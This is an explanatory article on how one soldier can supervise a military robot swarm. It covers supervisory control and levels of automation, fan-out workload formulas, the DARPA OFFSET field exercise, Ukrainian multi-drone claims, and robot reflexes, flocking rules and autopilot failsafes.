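# How One Operator Can Supervise a Military Robot Swarm: Reflexes, Standing Orders and Individual Override

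## What it means for one person to supervise a swarm

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves, so a person can direct them as a group. Some military swarms attack, while sensor swarms only observe and report, using cameras, microphones and similar instruments. The person who directs a swarm during a mission is called the operator. The US military and several drone companies now want a single operator to be able to direct a whole swarm.

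The practical problem is that each drone flown by hand occupies one pilot for as long as it is in the air. A platoon flying five drones this way has five soldiers looking at screens, and to fly five more, it must find five more pilots or stop flying drones by hand. *Factories can now build drones faster than armies can learn to use them*, an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, argues that production has already outpaced training, and that the advantage will go to forces that can command thousands of machines as one system.

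In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the department's statement. NextGen Defense reports that a $100 million prize challenge backs the search for a supplier, and that the swarm must stay within limits the operator sets. The Israeli drone maker Aeronautics says it has already shown one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. That company demonstration used only aircraft, so it falls well short of the Pentagon's goal of putting one person in charge of air, ground and sea vehicles together.

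In an invented example, a platoon holds a position overnight and has 40 robots to watch the approaches: 30 small drones and 10 ground robots. The approaches are a dirt track to the north, a wood to the east and a dry stream bed to the south. One soldier with a tablet is the operator. The ground robots sit still and watch for hours at a time, while the drones take turns in the air because their batteries will not last the night. None of the robots carries a weapon, but the platoon leader may open fire or ask for artillery based on a single report from one of them.

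Real projects are not far from this. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video in which ten quadcopters take off in formation and send aerial pictures to operators on the ground. In its OFFSET programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, envisaged small infantry units using much larger teams of air and ground robots in cities. The last field experiment involved more than 300 vehicles from two contractors, according to *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (DARPA, 2021). *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) cites a swarm of 174 ground and air vehicles under a single person. The number of robots in a trial does not, however, show how many a person can supervise well.

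### Supervising instead of steering

Remote control of robots ranges from direct control to supervisory control. The handbook chapter *Telerobotics* (2016) describes direct control as the user controlling the robot's motion without automated help. Under supervisory control, the person sets goals, monitors and intervenes, while the machine does the moment-to-moment steering.

Much of the thinking about supervisory control goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by comparing the computer to a supervisor's staff. The supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the supervisor. A supervisor with cleverer staff has to get involved less.

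They distinguish a strict sense of the term from a looser one, and the platoon's swarm needs both. In the strict sense the computer "closes the loop", which means it repeatedly measures something, compares the measurement with what it should be and corrects the difference, with only general authorisation from the person. A drone that holds its position in a gusting wind works like this, without reporting the gusts to the operator. In the looser sense the computer only translates a short command into many detailed ones, or a mass of data into a readable display.

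In this account, the supervisor's work is a cycle of five activities. Before dark, the operator plans, deciding which approaches matter most and how many robots to assign to each. The operator then instructs the swarm by entering the plan as orders that the software can carry out. For most of the night, the operator monitors the swarm and makes small adjustments, such as shifting a patrol line 50 metres. Occasionally the operator intervenes, interrupting the automatic behaviour to stop one task and start another. Afterwards, the operator learns from what happened. If wind in the eastern wood set off twenty false alarms, for example, the next night's plan should take account of it. Adjustments follow monitoring almost at once, while learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals.

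Sheridan and Hennessy describe a supervisor's behaviour as intermittent and mostly cognitive, whereas a pilot's is continuous and depends on hand and eye. They accept that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in the system at once, and might not be able to take it all in even with full access. The machine should therefore supply only the information needed for a decision, in the most understandable form, and draw attention to conditions such as failures.

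All of this saves effort only if the operator is willing to leave the robots alone. An operator who does not trust them will keep checking their low-level functions, and past some point would do better to control them directly. According to the 1984 account, that willingness depends on how trustworthy the system seems to the operator, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

Some experimental evidence supports leaving low-level control to the swarm. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple, fully autonomous swarms outperformed swarms whose low-level actions a person controlled. The same research found that people were better at adapting to unstructured environments. A wood at night is much less structured than a simulated foraging task, so the second finding probably matters more for the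 platoon than the first.

### How much the machine decides

Supervisory control covers a wide range of arrangements, and engineers needed a way to tell them apart. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were working on remotely controlled underwater vehicles when they proposed a ten-step scale, which became the standard reference for "levels of automation". At level one the person does everything, and at level ten the computer does. The steps in the middle are the interesting ones for a swarm:

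- At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- At level six, the computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it.
- At level seven, the computer acts, then tells the person what it did.

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), the first survey of its field, puts swarms at level seven or higher. A much lower level seems unlikely, because thirty drones avoiding trees and each other constantly make small corrections, and no one could approve each correction.

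But a single number is too coarse to describe a whole system. The platoon might be happy to let a drone choose its own route around a tree, but very unhappy to let it decide that a man carrying a long object is a soldier. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In the platoon's swarm, the robots gather information almost entirely by themselves, and software does much of the analysis, such as working out that three sightings are of the same vehicle. Choosing where a robot goes next is also mostly automatic, but people alone decide what the platoon does about the vehicle. The paper also warns that automating any of these functions changes what people do and doesn't merely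 take work away from them.

There is also a gap between what a machine can do and what its users let it do. Hussein and Abbass call the capability "automation" and the freedom "autonomy". Suppose the drones recognise vehicles well by day and badly in fog. If the operator lets them dismiss vehicles as harmless in fog, they have more autonomy than their capability justifies, and the platoon may miss a threat. If the operator insists on checking every vehicle on a clear day, the swarm's ability is wasted.

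The right setting can therefore change during a single night. The operator could change it, but that gives the operator more work. Software could change it based on its own estimate of the situation, but then a machine sets its own level of authority. Hussein and Abbass favour a mixture, in which the software might intervene only when time is very short. They acknowledge that many aspects of this remain poorly understood.

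### Why a swarm is more than 40 robots

Kolling and colleagues define a swarm by how its members coordinate. Each robot follows local rules based on its own state and on what is near it, including neighbouring robots, and the group behaviour emerges from these local interactions. By their definition, no robot in a swarm holds a description of what the group is doing. Other multi-robot systems have explicit goals and plans, and may give each robot a role. Forty robots that each follow their own route, without reference to the others, are not a swarm, even if one person launched them all.

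Flocking is the classic example. In the 1980s Craig Reynolds animated birds for computer graphics by giving each bird three rules: avoid collisions with its neighbours, match their velocity, and stay near the middle of them. The birds move like a flock, although no rule describes the flock as a whole.

Spreading out works in a similar way and is closer to what the platoon needs. In one method that Kolling and colleagues review, each robot moves as if obstacles and other robots were pushing it away. Robots that start in a cluster drift apart until the pushes balance. In experiments, 100 robots spread through a realistic office environment and settled. If the platoon's drones did this inside a boundary and one failed, its neighbours would no longer be pushed from that side, so they would move into the gap without anyone having to notice the loss or issue an order.

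A swarm is attractive to a single operator because drawing a search area on a map is one action whether there are 5 robots or 50, provided the robots can sort out the spacing themselves. But control is indirect. To get a different group pattern, the operator has to change the rules, their settings or the boundary, and then wait to see what the robots do.

The operator's role depends on whether control of the swarm is centralised or distributed. In a centralised design, one computer collects data from every robot, decides what each should do and sends the orders. This gives the operator a single picture of the swarm and a single place to enter instructions, but it depends heavily on the computer and the radio links. In a distributed design, each robot decides for itself from what it senses and what its neighbours transmit. The group can survive the loss of any member, but no robot has the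 whole picture, so somebody has to assemble one for the operator. Reliance on radio is a particular concern for armies because, as Barca points out, adversaries often jam it.

Barca reports a common view that a swarm has no central control at all, but observes that keeping a human operator probably requires some centralisation and some knowledge of the swarm's overall state. Barca still judges one virtual-reality system, with three real and six simulated robots, to be closer to an ordinary multi-robot system than to a true swarm, because every robot connects to a central control station. Hepworth, Yaxley and colleagues (2022) concede in *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*, a paper for the Australian Army, that their own definition of a swarm is partly incomplete, because some modern swarms include elements of central coordination.

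The platoon's swarm is a hybrid of this sort. Its robots handle spacing, collisions and gaps between themselves. A computer at the platoon's position stores the operator's orders, passes them on and collects the robots' reports. If jamming cuts the link to that computer, the robots can still keep their formation, but the operator no longer receives their reports.

### Reflexes, standing orders, filter and override

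Control of such a swarm can be divided into four parts. This division organises existing research and practice and does not come from any single military doctrine. Doctrine for swarms is still unfinished, and Hepworth and colleagues recommended experiments to develop it.

A reflex is a response that a robot carries out without human approval when its sensors detect a set condition. Swerving around a branch is a reflex, and so is flying back to recharge when the battery runs low.

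A standing order, such as "Watch the north track until 06:00", is a mission-level instruction that stays in force until it expires or someone changes or cancels it. It often uses a tactic, a named group behaviour such as surveying a building that the operator can start by choosing a few settings. Hepworth and colleagues arrange swarm abilities in a similar hierarchy, with the actions of individual robots at the bottom, behaviours such as dispersing or flocking above them, and tactics such as searching and mapping at the top.

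The filter is the software that determines which of the swarm's reports reach the operator, when, and in what form. It does the summarising that the staff do in Sheridan's comparison. It is probably the easiest of the four parts to overlook, because an operator cannot directly notice a report that never arrived.

Finally, an override is an operator's command to one robot that replaces what its reflexes or standing orders would have it do. In Sheridan and Hennessy's example, a lift operator sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. With a swarm, an override also shifts the operator from monitoring the group to making detailed decisions for one robot, while the other 39 carry on.

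Suppose that at 02:40 an unknown vehicle comes down the north track. A ground robot detects the engine noise and, by reflex, turns its camera towards it and starts recording. The standing order for the track is to keep any moving vehicle in view, so the nearest drone follows it while two others spread out to cover the gap. The filter merges the four robots' reports into one alert and ranks it above a low-battery notice and a probable deer. The operator opens the alert, cannot tell from the thermal image whether the truck is carrying soldiers or farm workers, and overrides the drone to bring it closer than its reflexes would normally allow. The operator then passes the clearer picture to the platoon leader, who has to decide what to do about the truck.

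## How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as a measure of how much of a user's attention a robot takes up. It depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below a chosen standard. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the robot back up to standard, including working out what is wrong.

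The formula follows from what the operator can do while a robot works alone. If a drone has just had the operator's help, the operator is free for one neglect time. Dividing that by the interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can help before the first drone needs attention again. Adding the first drone gives the total:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

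Suppose each of the platoon's robots can manage alone for 570 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's time. Fan-out is (570 + 30) / 30 = 20, which is half the swarm. To supervise all 40, the operator would need robots that can manage alone for 1,170 seconds, or would have to deal with each one in less than 15 seconds. Researchers still use this kind of calculation in planning. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, used a version of it to choose how many drones to test.

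By the same numbers, each robot takes up 30 seconds of the operator's attention in every 600, or 5%. Twenty robots would therefore take up all of the operator's time, leaving none for talking to the platoon leader. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the platoon's operator should supervise at most 14 robots.

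Shares of attention are also more useful than a single fan-out figure when the robots differ. The platoon's ground robots sit still, so each might need only 1% of the operator's attention. Ten of them would take 10%, while thirty drones at 5% each would take 150%, so making the ground robots more independent would barely help. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used measurements of how well robots tolerate neglect to work out which teams of robots one person could manage.

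*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can work alone and the time its operator believes it can. If a drone can work alone for 570 seconds but a nervous operator checks it after 270, the fan-out is 10, and a more capable drone would not raise it. An overconfident operator checks too late and leaves a robot in trouble. In three experiments reported in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a model with this split predicted the measured fan-out better than the older models, which overestimated it.

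### Robots that have to wait

The basic formula describes an ideal night on which each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice robots have to wait, and Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another robot or has not noticed a problem. If the platoon's robots wait 30 seconds on average, fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5, so the operator can manage ten robots.

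The time a robot spends waiting counts against the operator, even though the operator is not working on that robot, because a waiting robot is already performing below standard and fan-out only counts robots that perform acceptably. Otherwise, an operator could take on any number of robots by letting them wait longer. Cummings and Mitchell treat the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person can control.

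The test of this idea involved 12 people, nine of whom had some flying experience. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and the other with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the planning display. The simplest version was a table of times. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

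Waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits because the operator had not noticed a problem averaged 264 seconds. Including the waits in the harder session cut the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. The worst results came from a display meant to help operators by showing upcoming busy periods and suggesting schedule changes. Participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

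Only three people used each display, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But operators lost far more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to queues, even with only four aircraft to watch. The platoon's operator has ten times as many robots, any of which could be in trouble.

Average waiting time also hides the delays that occur when requests arrive together. If a truck on the north track causes four robots to ask for help at once, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last robot waits 90 seconds, even if the operator was idle for the previous hour.

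The formula also doesn't account for how urgent each request is. A drone that needs permission to move its patrol line can wait 90 seconds, but in that time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre. An operator who handles requests in the order they arrive could have a short average waiting time and still respond to the truck too late.

### Commanding groups

Fan-out treats every robot as a separate job. Command complexity describes how the operator's effort grows as the swarm does. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, explain it with the notation that computer scientists use for algorithms, where n is the number of robots:

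- **Constant effort, O(1).** One order covers the whole swarm, whatever its size, as when the operator draws a search area.
- **Effort that grows with the number of robots, O(n).** Each robot works independently and needs its own orders, so twice as many robots take twice as much work.
- **Effort that grows faster than the number of robots, O(>n).** The robots depend on each other and the operator has to coordinate them. An example is two vehicles pushing a box by its corners, where the operator must keep switching between them to keep the box straight.

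Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots at once. They conclude that larger swarms need orders at a higher level than the single robot. In *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues express the same relationship as an equation, multiplying the interaction time for one robot by a function of the number of robots the person is dealing with. In the simplest case the function equals that number, but a good swarm interface should make it grow more slowly.

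Suppose the platoon's operator divides the 40 robots into five groups of eight. If each group can manage for 570 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, just as a single robot did, the five groups take up 150 seconds in every 600, or 25% of the operator's time. Fan-out is still 20, but the unit is now a group of eight, so in theory one person could supervise 160 robots.

That is too optimistic, because a group can go 570 seconds without attention only if its members solve their own problems. If each robot still needs individual attention once every 600 seconds, a group of eight needs attention eight times in that period. The 40 robots together then need 1,200 seconds of help in every 600, the same as without grouping.

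The actual workload is probably somewhere in between. If the robots handle three quarters of their problems among themselves, the remaining ten requests take 300 seconds and the five group orders take 150, so the operator is busy 75% of the time. That is slightly above the level at which performance suffers, even if nothing unusual happens.

Grouping has another drawback, which Perkins's dissertation describes as a trade-off between team size and the operator's ability to see and direct individual robots. If a map marks the southern group as "on task", the operator may not notice that one of its drones has a fogged lens.

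### The OFFSET field exercise

The main field measurement of operator workload comes from the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the people directing one of the two contractors' swarms, a mix of ground and air robots from a team under Raytheon BBN. They conclude that one person can supervise a mixed swarm of 100 robots.

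The operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town and each robot's position. The team wrote a mission plan before each shift. The operator launched it in stages and added tactics as information came in, usually letting the software choose suitable robots nearby.

Two operators took turns, and the researchers recorded data in 12 shifts. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. The software used these data to estimate the operator's overall workload every five seconds. It classed an estimate of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

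Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were overload and none were underload. The paper reports 3.2% overload, apparently because it divides by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.

A third of the overload estimates came from one shift on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and the team tried to launch all 91 available robots at once. Many got in each other's way. The estimate peaked while the operator was trying to work out which robots were still stuck over the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been put out of action by the simulated enemy.

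The longest overload, 4 minutes 15 seconds, happened the following day. High winds and repeated radio network failures had kept almost all the robots on the ground, so the team restarted the system with 30 simulated robots. The operator was composing tactics and trying to issue them while the system kept malfunctioning. For those four minutes, this was evidently more work than supervising 91 real robots on a good network.

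Composing new tactics generally raised the estimated workload, and naming particular robots raised it further. Both operators complained about this. On one shift the software could not be trusted to separate real drones from simulated ones, so one operator had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The operator reported feeling "red lined" whenever automatic selection was unavailable. Instead of giving one order to a group, the operator had to make a separate decision for each robot.

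### How far the "Yes!" goes

Both operators had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues explain that they had to use team members because of the cost, the safety risks and the unfinished technology. That is reasonable, but it means the exercise cannot show how an infantry soldier would do after a two-week course. Rain also moved four of the 12 shifts to a hotel conference room, where the operators used only simulated robots.

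The workload figures are rough, even though they are given as percentages with a decimal point. The software that produced them came from an earlier experiment in which one person supervised one simulated aircraft. The headset could not be worn with an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average from that earlier work for visual workload. This is a serious gap because the job is largely looking at a swarm, and a fixed average cannot show when the operator has too much to see. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the team replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

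Other errors probably pushed the estimates up. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the software seems to have wrongly counted some of this as physical work. The operators also rated their own workload at an average of 33, lower than the software's estimate of about 47. The true share of overload could therefore have been higher or lower than 3.1%.

Even if the 3.1% figure is accurate, the effect of overload also depends on when it happens. Over an eight-hour night, 3.1% is about 15 minutes. The platoon may never notice those minutes if they are spread across the night in short bursts, but if they all come when vehicles appear on the north track, the operator is overloaded when the platoon needs a report.

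Recognising targets was also much easier than it would be in war. DARPA represented enemies, civilians and bombs with AprilTags, printed square codes that a camera can read. Once a robot had read a tag correctly, the software looked up what it stood for. The platoon's operator has to decide whether a warm blur in a truck is a soldier or a farm worker. Adams and colleagues accept that more recognition errors might increase workload, and they expect live video to increase it too.

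"A single human" accurately describes who entered the commands, but other people did much of the thinking and nearly all of the physical work. They set out the robots, changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the computer that passed on orders. One team member also told the operator which plans and tactics to issue. Both operators said that communicating with colleagues added to their workload.

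The figure of 100 also needs qualifying. On 16 November, after the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated robots to the 91 real ones, and the operator deployed 103 different robots. That total counts every robot used, not the number moving at once. The next day, more than 100 robots had orders at the same time, but all of them were simulated. Two operators shared the largest shift, which had 140 real robots in the launch area. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) puts the whole fleet at 183 robots, short of the 250 the team had intended to bring.

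So the exercise is good evidence that an expert, with help, can direct dozens of real robots for a few hours and keep a normal workload most of the time. That is still far more robots than anyone could fly individually. The platoon has a different problem, because its operator must stay alert through a long night when very little may happen. Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom can also make people lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on and what comes next. The OFFSET exercise provides no evidence about this effect because none of its 12 shifts included any underload.

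The 174-robot swarm that Barca cites came from the other OFFSET contractor, Northrop Grumman. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled its 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots at the same event, but their team had five roles. A commander made the plan, an operator turned it into orders for the swarm, and an engineer watched the network and dealt with faults in individual robots. A field operations officer and a support crew looked after the machines. The team divided the work this way so that no one person would be overloaded. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for the support crew to shrink as the technology matures.

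Since OFFSET, researchers have begun to study professional drone pilots. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) covers baseline workload and situation awareness among pilots at Wing, a drone-delivery company. Studying professionals addresses one of OFFSET's weaknesses, its reliance on developers, but delivering parcels is very different from watching for an enemy.

### When the swarm changes size

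The platoon's swarm will change size during the night. Drones return to charge, some break down, and the platoon leader may send a few elsewhere. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examined how such changes affect the operator.

In two online studies with 34 participants in total, each participant watched a series of seven-second clips in which 4 to 24 simulated drones, in four colours, flocked across a map. Partway through each clip one drone vanished. The participant then reported its colour and rated the mental workload from one to seven. The researchers compared clips with the same number of drones according to whether the previous clip had shown more, fewer or the same number.

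After a small increase in the number of robots, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had not changed. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the strain of the larger swarm had carried over. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

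Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change "shocks" people into a mental reset, and they count this as support for one of their hypotheses. This is a little generous, because the hypothesis was that larger jumps would move workload further from its usual level, and the ratings moved closer to it. Several participants described large jumps as stressful or surprising, so the idea of a reset may be right, but it needs a study designed to test it.

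The researchers recommend adding robots a few at a time. For the platoon, this would mean returning charged drones to the operator's display two at a time instead of eight at once. This has almost no downside, so it is probably worth doing even on limited evidence. But the participants only had to spot a missing drone, which software could do for them, and the researchers say real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

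### What military ratios count

Armies and manufacturers quote drone-to-operator ratios more often than they publish measurements of workload. Many recent claims come from Ukraine, which is short of soldiers and so has a strong reason to want fewer pilots. Fink and Westlake (2026) argue in *NATO Drones* that NATO should quickly follow Ukraine's lead on swarms.

The best-known case is Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose software coordinates drones from different makers. A Wall Street Journal report, which the Greek outlet To Vima republished as *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, relies on a Ukrainian officer who uses the system. The officer typically flies three drones, one to find the target and two to bomb it. Other units have used as many as eight, and the company has tested the software with up to 25. Each mission takes three people (a planner, a navigator and a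 drone operator), compared with nine without the software.

With three people for three drones, the report's ratio of drones to people is one to one. It rises to three to one if only the drone operator is counted, and to 25 to one if only the largest test is counted. The most meaningful comparison is probably the reduction from nine people to three, because it includes the planner and the navigator. Even that reduction depends partly on letting the drones decide when to drop their bombs, a decision the platoon's robots will never face.

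Defense One (2025) reports that, according to Swarmer's founder, Ukrainian forces have used the software in more than 70,000 operations, but this figure doesn't show how many drones each operator had. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that the officer's own unit had used the system just over 100 times.

Other Ukrainian claims are also more modest than the American ones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) says that a unit called Lasar's Group puts a single pilot in charge of a raid by five bomber drones. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system for cargo drones already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones take off one after another. The operator can switch between them with one click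 and flies each by hand only in the final minutes.

The cargo system fits the fan-out formula unusually well. Suppose each flight takes 30 minutes and the operator flies the last three by hand. Neglect time is then 27 minutes, interaction time is three, and fan-out is ten. The drones leave one at a time, so they should also arrive one at a time, and the operator should not have to land two at once. A platoon watching for an enemy cannot stagger its robots' needs this way, because the enemy decides when several will need attention together.

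The platoon's ratio of 40 to one counts only the soldier with the tablet. The small drones in OFFSET flew for about 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, and people changed the batteries by hand. If the platoon kept six of these drones in the air, each lasting 20 minutes, somebody would have to change 18 batteries an hour, or 144 in an eight-hour night. Automatic charging pads would remove most of that work, but a soldier would still have to fetch any drone that came down in the wood.

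## Reflexes that run without an order

When a robot handles an event by itself, the operator can attend to something else, and some events happen too fast for the operator to handle. A drone flying through the eastern wood at 10 metres a second reaches a branch 8 metres ahead in 0.8 seconds. The operator could not notice an alert, understand it and send a command in that time, so the drone needs a reflex.

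An engineer who writes a reflex has to specify its trigger, its response, its priority over other behaviour and the condition that ends it. The platoon's robots might have these:

| Reflex | Trigger | Response | Priority | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | Obstacle within 8 metres on the flight path | Steer around it | Highest | The path is clear |
| Recharge | Battery at 25% | Fly to a charging pad | Below swerving, above standing orders | The drone has landed |
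| Record | Engine noise above a set level | Turn the camera towards it and record | Lowest | A minute passes without noise |

A reflex's end condition is easy to forget. A drone that climbs to escape a hawk also needs a rule for coming back down, or it may spend the rest of its flight too high to see anything useful.

Reflexes belong in the fastest of the three software layers that Gat (1998) describes in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. This layer reacts to current sensor readings, while a middle layer keeps a record of past events and a slow layer makes predictions and plans. A plan can go out of date while the robot is carrying it out, and Gat describes researchers chasing a robot to press its emergency stop after a wrong turn. A reflex avoids this problem but keeps no record of earlier readings. If a smooth wall deflects the robot's sonar pulse, the robot may drive into the wall even though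 it detected it a second earlier.

A learned policy also turns sensor readings into actions, but it comes from training examples, so nobody can look up its exact trigger. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) warn in *GURU* that a vision system trained on summer images can behave differently once the leaves change colour. In their design for safety-critical automation, learned components propose actions, fixed rules check every consequential one, and a person can override the result. The design builds on the older Simplex arrangement, in which a simple, verified controller takes over whenever a more capable but unverified one nears the limits of safe operation. Many real reflexes combine fixed and learned parts. The recording reflex has a fixed response, but the software that recognises an engine may be learned, in which case the reflex is only as predictable as that software.

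A reflex runs only when an event triggers it, unlike a standing order, which applies whether or not anything happens. Reflexes are normally in place before the robot sets off, but an order can still change their settings, for example by letting drones fly closer to vehicles on one road.

### Layers that suppress one another

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, proposed building a robot from layers of complete behaviours, which he called a subsumption architecture. The lowest layer avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the one above that makes it explore. Engineers finish and debug each layer before adding another on top, and the lower layers keep running. Most researchers at the time thought a robot should instead build a model of its surroundings, plan a route through it and then carry out the plan.

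The lower two layers work like this:

1. Twelve sonar sensors measure the distance to nearby objects. The software treats each detected point as if it pushed the robot away, and adds up the pushes: F = Σ uᵢ / dᵢ². Here dᵢ is the distance to point i and uᵢ is the direction away from it. An object at 1 metre therefore pushes four times as hard as one at 2 metres.
2. If F is large enough, a module called Runaway sends a command to turn and move away. A separate module, Collide, stops the robot if something is directly ahead.
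3. The wandering layer picks a new heading about every ten seconds. Its Avoid module combines that heading with F, so the robot goes roughly the chosen way but bends around obstacles.
4. Avoid's command then replaces Runaway's on its way to the motors. Brooks calls this suppression.

For a suppression time T, which Brooks sets to 20 in one example, the rule is:

motor command = Avoid's command, if one arrived within the last T; otherwise Runaway's command

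A related mechanism, inhibition, blocks a message without replacing it. Suppression helps with safety because if the wandering layer crashes and stops sending commands, T runs out and Runaway's commands get through again. The wandering layer also has no connection that could block Collide's stop signal.

Brooks's robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". Later results were mixed. Gat reports that there is no record of Herbert, a robot built this way to collect soda cans, completing the task flawlessly. Gat also cites the criticism that a lower layer should sometimes override a higher one. This is plainly true of the platoon's drones, because the software that follows a truck should not be able to switch off the swerve.

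Two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, had higher layers that gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their output. They ran dozens of trials without failing, though their job was easier than Herbert's. Their design is probably the better model for the platoon. The tracking software would supply a heading, and the avoidance software would change it as much as safety required.

### Flocking and the problem of conflicting reflexes

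In a swarm, the trigger is often another robot. The three flocking rules in Reynolds's *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (1987) now usually go by the names separation (avoid collisions), alignment (match velocity) and cohesion (stay near the middle). Reynolds describes them in words, but a simple version for robot i, with position pᵢ and velocity vᵢ, is:

separation = Σ (pᵢ − pⱼ) / |pᵢ − pⱼ|³

alignment = (average of vⱼ) − vᵢ

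cohesion = (average of pⱼ) − pᵢ

The sum and averages include only nearby robots, indexed by j. Separation pushes four times as hard when the distance to a neighbour halves. Because each robot responds only to its neighbours, a flock can split around an obstacle and rejoin on the other side.

Small changes to such rules can greatly change how the group moves. Kolling and colleagues describe a model of animal groups with zones of repulsion, orientation and attraction around each animal. Different zone sizes and starting conditions produce four distinct patterns, including a rotating ring. The platoon's drones need separation most of the time, because cohesion would pull them together and leave approaches unwatched. They would need all three rules only when moving as a group.

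The rules can also conflict. Reynolds first combined them with a weighted average, which worked "pretty well" in ordinary flight but badly in emergencies. Suppose a drone must accelerate left at 4 metres per second squared to avoid a tree ahead, but right at the same rate to avoid a neighbour on its left. If the two rules have equal weight, the average is zero and the drone flies into the tree.

Reynolds's solution was to limit total acceleration and allocate it in order of priority. If avoiding the tree comes first, it uses 4 to the left. That leaves only 1 to the right for avoiding the neighbour, so the drone accelerates left at 3, and the lower-priority rules get nothing until the emergency is over. The drone passes closer to its neighbour than it should, but it misses the tree. The order of priority can change with the situation.

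But priorities cannot fix a badly designed response. If a rule simply repels a drone from obstacles, an obstacle directly in its path pushes it straight backwards, so the drone slows down without turning. Reynolds therefore preferred a rule that finds the obstacle's nearest visible edge and steers for a point one body length beyond that edge.

### Batteries, boundaries and lost links

Commercial drones already have such reflexes, usually called failsafes. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for open-source autopilot software, covers geographic limits and lost connections. The simplest geographic limit, or geofence, is an invisible cylinder around the take-off point. The failsafe starts only when the drone flies too far out or too high, so the operator should draw the fence inside the real limit. A drone flying at 10 metres a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared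 needs another 10 metres to stop, and more with a tailwind. The fence also depends on the drone's estimate of its position, so false GPS signals can move it.

An older edition of PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes several low-battery warning levels, so a drone can warn its user before it has to act. A fixed battery percentage is still a crude trigger for the platoon, because a drone that must fly 2 kilometres home into a headwind needs more in reserve than one hovering over the charging pads.

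A lost radio link is harder to deal with. After a set delay, a drone running PX4 can hover, return, land or shut down. Users can also set it to ignore the loss of manual control in certain modes, such as a pre-planned mission.

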